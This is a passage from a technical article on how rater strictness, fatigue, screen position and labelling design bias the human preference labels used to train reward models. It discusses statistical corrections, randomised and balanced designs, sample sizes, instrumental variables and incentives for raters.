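On PRISM, this adjustment lowered the typical error in predicting the ratings of 1,394 people from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100, a reduction of 8.6%. Offsets alone reduced it by 7.5%, and they helped even when Raj shuffled the reward scores to remove any information about the responses. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning how generous each person was, which cancels out when the same person compares two responses. Raj proves that the adjustment can't change which response the reward model scores higher as long as every slope is positive, and accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with and without it.

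The method can still help when the size of a score matters as well as the order. It needs about five ratings from each person, and with only three it did worse than a common adjustment. It also made predictions worse for 28% of raters, and Raj warns that pulling estimates towards the average may misrepresent people from groups with few ratings. Demographics can't replace individual records, since only gender, out of six characteristics tested, clearly predicted the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. The error fell by only 0.5% on MultiPref, which contains preferences on an ordered scale instead of ratings out of 100.

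### Dropping the unusual raters

The simplest correction is filtering, which sets some raters' weights to zero. It is a good way to handle raters who click at random. For other raters, the result depends on which measure the developer uses to decide whom to remove.

Strictness is a poor reason to exclude anyone from a comparison task, because a very strict rater may still be excellent at telling which response is better. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging raters in the most extreme 5% on strictness or on use of the middle of the scale, mainly to identify who needs more training. In a large pool, a percentile rule always flags someone, even if all the raters are good. In their own pool of 15, 5% is less than one person.

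Consistency is a better criterion, but it may be related to raters' opinions. In PluriHarms, leaving out the less consistent raters probably changed about 11% of the verdicts on harm. Filtering by agreement with the majority also risks removing people for their opinions. Suppose 80 raters pick the short answer about necklaces 60% of the time and 20 raters pick it 20% of the time. Removing the 20 raises the short answer's share from 52% to 60%. The 60% figure is better if the 20 were copying a chatbot's answers, but if they like thorough answers, the developer has removed a fifth of the people whose preferences the labels were supposed to represent.

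Filtering can't remove an effect that nearly everyone shares. If 90 raters out of 100 lean towards the left-hand response, the other 10 will agree with the majority less often, so a strict enough filter will remove them first.

### Raters and items that share no links

Every method that estimates raters and responses together needs some overlap between them. In the first example, the comparison between A and B depended entirely on response C. Without it, the strict rater's 50% and the lenient rater's 73% have at least two explanations. A could be one point better, with raters two points apart in strictness. Or the raters could be equally strict, with B one point better. The reason is that the model contains only the difference between quality and strictness, and for any number c

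θ − α = (θ + c) − (α + c)

If one rater's strictness and the quality of everything that rater judged both increase by the same amount, the predicted ratings stay the same. More ratings of A and B wouldn't separate strictness from quality, and neither would a more sophisticated model, unless it added an assumption from outside the data.

One shared response removes this freedom, and the link can be indirect. If rater 1 shares responses with rater 2, and rater 2 shares others with rater 3, all three are on one scale. But errors build up along the chain. If the gap in strictness is measured to within 0.3 points at each link, the gap between raters 1 and 3 is uncertain by about 0.4. The odour study's link was two odours that appeared in every set. Zhang and Esposito relied on reviewer A, who scored every batch, and note that strictness must also stay constant and that neither reviewer may receive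 harder recordings than the other.

Strictness cancels in comparisons, but choices still depend only on the product of a_k and the difference between the responses, so the two can't be estimated separately, just as a response's value couldn't be separated from a hurried rater's caution. A careful rater with a_k = 2 picks the better of two responses 0.5 points apart 73% of the time. So does a careless rater with a_k = 0.5 when the responses are 2 points apart. If one vendor labels all the medical prompts and another labels all the coding prompts, the labels can't show whether the first vendor's raters are careless or the medical pairs are close. A reward model can connect the two sets through similarities in the text, but only by assuming that a quality such as clarity is worth the same in both.

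Correcting for differences in taste takes more than having raters compare the same pairs of responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between two responses can't reveal what types of rater a pool contains, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly. The pairs would also split evenly if half the raters ranked them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. Nobody in the first pool ranks B last, but half the raters in the second pool do, so a developer looking for a response that everyone can accept would choose B for the first pool and C for the second.

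The two pools look identical when each anonymous rater supplies one label. If a rater judged all three pairs consistently, the developer could work out the same ranking as if the rater had put the responses in order, but only if the developer had recorded which labels came from the same person.

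## Can random assignment and causal designs remove rater effects?

Statistical corrections fail when the labels contain no links between raters, items and conditions. A developer can create those links in advance by randomly assigning who judges which pair, when, and on which screen. Random assignment prevents a rater effect from favouring one response just because of how the work was scheduled. It doesn't make raters less tired or hurried, so part of the effect stays in the average.

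### Responses as treatments

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe preference labels using the terms of medical trials. The prompt and its two responses are the treatment, and the label is the outcome. Each rater has a potential label for every pair they could have seen, but the developer observes only the label for the pair the rater saw. The reward model has to predict the other labels.

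Labelling conditions affect the label, as do the responses being judged. If every pair has the same chance of reaching a tired rater, tiredness is equally likely to affect any of them. Confounding arises when the condition is correlated with the responses. For example, if the night shift judges every pair from a new model, nobody can separate the effect of tiredness from the effect of the model's style.

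Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list three assumptions that together let a developer read the labels as effects of the responses:

- Consistency: the recorded label is the rater's potential label for that pair.
- Unconfoundedness: nothing unrecorded influences both which pairs a rater sees and what the rater prefers.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing. If raters differ in ways that matter, each kind of rater needs some chance of seeing every combination.

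Random assignment can ensure that the last two assumptions hold, but only for what a developer randomises. A software fault that swaps labels would still violate consistency.

Screen position shows what this achieves. Suppose response A is 1 point better than response B, and raters favour the left side by 0.5 points (more than most studies suggest). If A is always on the left, it wins 82% of the time and the reward model learns a lead of 1.5 points. If A is always on the right, it wins 62% of the time and the lead is 0.5. With random sides,

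share for A = (0.818 + 0.622) / 2 = 0.720

fitted lead = log(0.720 / 0.280) = 0.94

Neither response now gains from its position. The fitted lead is still slightly below 1, because averaging two different probabilities moves the result towards 50%. Recording which side each response was on also fixes this, because A's log-odds are 1.5 on the left and 0.5 on the right, which average exactly 1. A developer can add a term for the left side's pull to the Bradley-Terry formula during training and drop it afterwards. This works fully only if the pull is the same for every pair.

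### The average still depends on the mix

Effects that act on the text itself don't cancel like this. For example, raters might pick the short answer about necklaces 60% of the time when fresh and 75% of the time late in a shift. Random scheduling gives every pair the same mix of fresh and tired raters. The short answer then gets 67.5% of the labels if half of them come late in a shift and 63% if a fifth do, and each figure is the correct average for its mix.

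A developer can change the mix of labelling conditions afterwards by weighting the labels. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) uses this method, called importance weighting, for texts that reach readers at random with known probabilities. The same calculation works for labelling conditions. If a fifth of the labels come late and the developer wants them to count for half, each late label gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 and each early one a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Weighting reduces precision, and 10,000 labels weighted this way give about as much as 6,400 unweighted ones. The method cannot be used if there are no late labels.

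The paper also assumes that one person's answers don't depend on the texts that other people receive. Raters who discuss their work could violate this assumption. Carry-over creates a similar problem within one rater's work, because the text shown for one label can affect the next label.

### What does each design leave behind?

Some designs break a link between conditions and responses, while others only measure a rater effect.

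| Design | What it does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random sides | Stops either response from gaining by its position | Slight shrinkage, unless the analysis includes the side |
| Separate random order for each rater | Breaks the link between an item and its place in the queue | Carry-over within each rater's own order |
| Balanced sequences | Spread carry-over from the previous condition evenly | Longer carry-over and effects of the rater's own choices |
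| Random assignment of raters to pairs | Breaks the link between raters' tastes and the pairs they judge | The average taste of the pool |
| Overlapping raters | Measure differences between raters on the same pairs | Anything the raters share |
| Repeat items | Measure how consistent each rater is | Habits that a rater repeats |
| Reference pairs | Measure changes between periods | The cause of the change, and different changes on other pairs |
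| Random timers or screens | Measure the effects of those conditions | Conditions that the developer didn't vary |

Random order works less well when each pair gets only one label. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* makes this point about figure skating, where an earlier study found that performing one place later raised a skater's percentile by about 2% on average. Drawing lots gives every skater the same chance of a good position, but those drawn early are still at a disadvantage. A labelling project can draw a new order for each rater, so that a pair with many labels appears early for some raters and late for others, but a pair with one label is still affected by its position in one rater's order. Across the dataset, that effect becomes noise instead of a bias towards particular pairs.

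Repeat items can show whether a rater's standards change while they are labelling. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled 1,000 passages from research papers in separate random orders. In each of two batches, each person unknowingly relabelled 40 items from early in their order, which reappeared later under new identifiers. Forty repeats can reveal only a large change, because if a fifth of the labels changed, the net shift in one direction would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points for one person in one batch.

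### Balancing what comes before

Balanced sequences come from agricultural and medical experiments in which the same plot or patient receives several treatments in turn. Suppose raters score responses from four models, A to D, one at a time. A is so good that whatever follows it loses 0.3 points by contrast. These two schedules put each model in each place once:

| Rater | Simple rotation | Balanced |
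|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B C D |
| 2 | B C D A | B D A C |
| 3 | C D A B | C A D B |
| 4 | D A B C | D C B A |

In the simple rotation, B follows A three times, so its average falls by 0.225 points, while C and D lose nothing. In the balanced schedule, B, C and D each follow A once and lose 0.075 points. The ranking among those three is now fair, but A still has a small advantage because it never follows itself. Repeating the last model in each balanced row (for example, A B C D D) removes that advantage, because all four models then lose 0.06 points.

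*Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* (Williams, 1949) shows how to build schedules that balance carry-over from one condition to the next. A schedule needs one row per condition if the number of conditions is even, and two if it is odd. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* explains that researchers usually balance only for carry-over from the immediately preceding condition, because designs for longer carry-over are cumbersome. They often leave a gap between treatments so the earlier effect can fade.

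Spacing out related items is useful for raters too. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) compared three summarisation systems on 255 sets of related items, with three annotators. The order rotated so that each system appeared in each position equally often, and annotators saw at least 20 other items between related ones. Balancing which system came immediately before each of the others would have needed six orders instead of three, but the spacing made direct contrast between related items less likely.

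Balancing suits a handful of models or screen designs, but it can't cover thousands of different prompts, where a separate random order is the practical choice. It also controls only what raters see, so it can't balance habits that depend on their own earlier answers, such as picking the right-hand response after several choices on the left.

### Giving every rater a random share

Survey researchers call a design "interpenetrated" when it assigns respondents to interviewers at random. If two interviewers' average answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the interviewers must be the cause. The same logic applies to raters. If each rater judges a random share of the pairs and one picks the longer response far more often than the others, the difference comes from the rater rather than the pairs.

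*The anchoring method*, a paper published by Statistics Canada, describes how such designs fail in practice. Daytime interviewers reach more people without jobs, and managers send experienced interviewers to the most difficult respondents. Some interviewers also persuade more people to take part. The same problems could arise on a labelling project if raters skip hard pairs or work in different time zones, or if a manager reserves medical questions for the best raters.

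Partial randomisation is a cheaper compromise. If one vendor labels medicine and another labels coding, the developer can also send a random tenth of each vendor's pairs to the other. Comparing both vendors' labels on those pairs shows how they differ on each subject.

When respondents are not randomly assigned to interviewers, *The anchoring method* uses an anchoring variable to estimate how much of the apparent difference between interviewers comes from differences between their respondents. The ideal anchor is related to the answers of interest but unaffected by the interviewer. In a survey, the respondent's age might work. Raters of model outputs cannot affect the length of a response, but length is a poor indicator of quality, so a suitable anchor for preference labels may be hard to find.

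### How many labels does a test need?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a timer raises the shorter response's share from 50% to 53%. A shift of that size can noticeably change a trained model. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs

labels per group = 7.85 × 2 × 0.25 / 0.03² ≈ 4,360

The 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates, and 0.25 is the variance of an evenly split choice. Detecting a shift half as large would take four times as many labels.

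This calculation treats every label as independent. If each rater works either with or without the timer, a few raters who like short answers could land in the same group. The design effect is the factor by which this raises the number of labels needed:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of labels per rater, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between raters. With 50 labels per rater and ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 1.98. Each group then needs about 8,600 labels, from about 173 raters.

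The 0.02 correlation comes from surveys. *The anchoring method* cites a 1986 review of nine telephone surveys, which found average correlations between 0.002 and 0.02. A later study found a correlation of about 0.30 for physical measurements, which gives a design effect of about 15 when each interviewer does 50 interviews. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters. It could be low because a rater's strictness cancels out when comparing two responses, or high if raters differ strongly in the length they prefer.

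*Activating the Annotator* (2026) shows how much the unit of analysis can matter. Each participant rated the harm of ten items. The average rating was 3.12 among the 60 people who rated after an extra elicitation step and 2.78 among the 44 who rated without it. The p-value for the difference was 0.029 with people as the sample and below 0.0001 with individual ratings as the sample. If the tests are otherwise comparable, the design effect was at least 3, which implies a correlation of about 0.24 or more between ratings from the same person. This correlation is probably higher than for preference labels because harm ratings also reflect how strict each rater is.

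The same study reports that elicitation changed which group people thought an item targeted (chi-squared of 25.45, p = 0.0003), but it tested this only on individual judgments. Dividing the statistic by a design effect of 3 would leave about 8, below the 12.6 needed for significance. The true design effect for this question may be smaller, so this makes the finding uncertain but doesn't show that it is wrong.

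Each extra label from the same rater adds less information. For comparing the groups, one rater's labels are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between that rater's labels. When ρ is 0.02, the limit is 50, however many labels the rater supplies. Labels from raters in the same workplace can also be correlated. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200 and give one label each. With a correlation of 0.1 within clusters, their labels are worth about 48 independent ones. If a developer gives one vendor a timer and another vendor none, each group has only one cluster, so no number of labels can separate the timer's effect from other differences between the vendors.

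Developers need fewer raters if each one works both with and without the timer, in random order. Lasting differences between raters then cancel, and about 170 raters giving 50 labels each are enough, instead of about 345 in all. This assumes that the timer affects everyone about equally and that its effect stops when the timer does. The second assumption may fail. People who had trained an AI to play the ultimatum game kept their changed behaviour after they stopped training it. For conditions with lasting effects, developers have to assign each rater to a single condition and accept the design effect.

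Developers can use the same labels to test the effects of a timer, the screen layout and the order of the questions if a separate coin flip decides each one. But finding out whether a timer does more harm on one layout than on another takes about four times as many labels as detecting an average timer effect of the same size.

### When users write the prompts they judge

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that when users compare answers to their own questions, their aims can be a confounder, influencing both the prompt and the choice of answer. For example, medical experts may ask more specialised questions and also prefer more technical answers.

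Suppose experts pick a technical answer 80% of the time and non-experts 30% of the time, whatever the question. If experts write 90% of the specialised questions and 10% of the general ones, technical answers win 75% of the labels on specialised questions and 35% on general ones. A reward model would learn to favour technical answers to specialised questions, although nobody's preference depended on the question. A non-expert who asked a specialised question would then get a technical answer.

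If the developer instead assigns questions at random to an equal mix of experts and other users, raters prefer technical answers 55% of the time on both kinds of question. This removes the confounding, but 55% is an average across the two groups and matches neither group's preferences. Raters may also misunderstand questions they would never have asked, so random assignment can lose information about what the original user wanted.

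Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the problem on a version of HH-RLHF in which Siththaranjan and colleagues had given every pair two artificial labels, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They varied how often a rater's aim matched the type of prompt, and gave the reward models each label's aim as an input. When aim and prompt type always matched in the training data, as in the original dataset, all three models scored below 55% on mismatched pairs. Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatches.

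Recording a labelling condition is therefore not enough. If tired raters only ever judge coding questions, a reward model given data on who was tired still can't learn how tired raters judge medical ones. One of the three models had extra training to keep the rater's aim out of its internal representation of the text. This helped considerably when aims and types of text were strongly but not completely linked, but it could not make up for a complete lack of overlap. The test was also easier than real projects, where a user's aims are usually unknown.

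Random assignment of raters doesn't separate qualities that occur together in the responses. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar created labels from a known formula that gave a quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three-quarters to following instructions. They then tested reward models on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy on these pairs was 64.5% when the two qualities were unrelated in the training data and 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. Accuracy on pairs like those in the training data stayed between 67% and 70%. In the full UltraFeedback dataset, the correlation between the two qualities is 0.63.

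A developer may find that tired raters prefer short answers but not know whether the raters dislike length or detail. To find out, the developer needs some long answers with little detail and some short answers with a lot of detail. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend deliberately varying answers in this way rather than collecting data passively.

### Would an instrumental variable help?

Economists use instrumental variables when they can't randomise the cause they care about. The instrument is something that changes that cause but has no other route to the outcome. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes this as a remedy for reward models that learn to like surface features. His suggested instrument is a randomly assigned response template that fixes the format independently of the content. The estimate is

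effect of quality = Cov(instrument, preference) / Cov(instrument, quality)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together.

A valid instrument must change the cause, be independent of unrecorded influences on the outcome, and affect the outcome only through the cause (the exclusion restriction). *IV-ICL* (2026) proves that its synthetic instruments satisfy the last two conditions, because a random draw creates each instrument after a trial has already fixed the outcomes. A real instrument comes before the label, so researchers have to argue that it affects the label only through the cause.

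Random templates would satisfy independence but probably fail the other two conditions. A template that leaves the content unchanged hardly changes quality. Raters can also see the format and may like it for its own sake, which is the influence Fokoué wants to remove. Suppose a template with bullet points raises quality by 0.1 points, which adds 2 percentage points to a response's share, and raters' liking for bullet points adds another 4. The formula gives (2 + 4) / 0.1 = 60 percentage points per point of quality, when the true figure is 2 / 0.1 = 20. Random templates are still useful as a simple experiment on how much raters like bullet points.

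Instrumental variables are better suited to a condition that a developer can encourage but not impose, such as rest. The platform could offer breaks to randomly chosen raters. Suppose the offer raises the share of raters who rest from 20% to 70% and lowers the rate at which raters choose the short response from 66% to 63%. The estimated effect of resting is −3 / 0.5, or −6 percentage points, for the people who rest only if offered a break. The exclusion restriction would fail if the offer also made raters feel better about the job, or if those who took breaks then received different pairs.

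This method needs a lot of data. If resting changes the share by only 3 points, the offer changes it by 1.5 points, so each group needs about 17,400 labels even before accounting for the design effect. When a developer can randomise a condition directly, using an instrument instead requires more labels and more assumptions for no benefit.

### How adaptive selection can undo randomisation

Labelling every possible pair is too expensive, so developers often let an algorithm use earlier labels to choose the most informative ones, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes. Rater effects in the earlier labels then influence which pairs later raters see. If the evening shift gets the pairs on which the morning shift was most divided, evening raters will agree less often, and the developer may attribute this to fatigue rather than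 to harder pairs.

The rule for requesting another label can create a bias, even when raters are assigned at random. Suppose raters split evenly on a pair of responses. The platform accepts any label that matches the reward model's prediction, and otherwise asks a new rater and keeps the new label. The predicted winner then gets 50% of the final labels from first raters and another 25% from second raters, or 75% in total. From these labels, the reward model learns to score that response 1.1 points higher than the other, although raters favoured the two equally.

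Methods for choosing pairs may also assume that all the labels come from one person. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents such a method and tests it mainly on artificial labels. The paper also reports an experiment with labels from crowd workers, and suggests that a crowd may hold several different preferences, which the algorithms could find hard to capture. It leaves adapting the method to several raters for future work.

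Choosing raters adaptively carries a similar risk. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes a system that takes mood and fatigue into account when choosing who labels an item. If it sends hard items to fresh raters, the labels may improve, but the fresh raters' recorded agreement may fall below that of tired raters because their items are harder.

Keeping some choices random is a partial remedy. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019), which chose survey questions adaptively, suggests an "epsilon-greedy" rule that usually follows the algorithm but occasionally picks a question at random. The order effects in its Facebook survey were usually below 0.2 standard deviations, which the paper calls small. But if raters were evenly split between two responses, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would shift the split by 10 percentage points, over three times the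 shift in the timer example.

If 10% of labels come from randomly selected pairs, a developer would need about 87,000 labels to collect the 8,720 random ones that a simple test for a 3-point shift requires. Recording the probability that each pair was selected makes better use of the data, because importance weights can then correct for the algorithm's uneven selection. This works only if every pair had some chance of being selected.

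### Does paying for consistency produce better labels?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose using repeat items to set raters' pay. They assume that a rater judges a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If careful raters waver on a share δ of repeats, the chance of giving the same label twice is

P(same label) = 1/2 + η × (1 − δ) / 2

With δ at 0.1, a rater who is careful 80% of the time repeats 86% of their labels. Unlike expert checks, measuring how often raters repeat their labels doesn't require them to share an expert's taste. Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four preference datasets, an expert would need to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels to judge one rater reliably.

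They compare a fixed bonus for passing a consistency threshold with pay that rises steadily with the score. Both fall short of an ideal contract, in which the developer could directly observe how careful raters are. In their model, going from 25 repeats to 100 cuts that shortfall to about a quarter of its original size under steady pay, but only to about two-fifths under a bonus.

The weak point is the assumption that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent and earns the highest pay, even if the platform swaps the sides. Swapping does catch a rater who always clicks on the left. An honest rater who finds two responses about equally good will sometimes choose differently the second time. In the three-day repeat test, raters gave the same preference 68% of the time. If careful raters always repeated their choices, the formula would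 imply that these raters were careful on only 36% of pairs, but many of the pairs may have been close.

Paying for consistency could therefore encourage raters to replace their judgment with a simple rule, which would turn random noise into a systematic shift. Developers can reduce this risk by repeating comparisons that have a clear winner, including some where the obvious shortcut gives the wrong answer. They should also pay a random group of raters a flat rate. If raters paid for consistency pick the longer response more often than this group, the payment scheme is changing their preferences.

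### What random assignment can't settle

Drift that affects all raters can't be detected within a single month, because it changes every group equally. Developers can hold back a random part of January's pairs until March, so that old and new pairs are judged by the same standards. Reference pairs can show how far those standards have moved. Neither method shows whether January's or March's standards are better. The study of research ideas also suggests that different kinds of item can drift by different amounts.

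Researchers can't measure the effect of a condition that never varies. If every rater has a three-minute limit, the labels contain no information about what raters would choose with ten minutes. Some conditions are easy to vary for a small random group, but others raise ethical problems. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing raters under neutral conditions with raters under induced stress, but say that such studies would need ethical review because they could retraumatise people.

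Even a perfect experiment doesn't determine which preferences a developer should train on. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk ask "whose preferences, in what state, define alignment?" In the necklace example, random scheduling can establish that fresh raters pick the short answer 60% of the time and tired raters 75%. A developer whose raters stand in for the designers would probably train on the fresh raters' choices, but one who wants to serve people at the end of a working day has some reason to consider the tired raters' choices.

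When labels are meant to give the public a say, discarding those made by tired raters can also change who gets a say. If raters choose their own hours, removing late-night labels excludes people who can only work at night, and their tastes may differ for reasons unrelated to tiredness.
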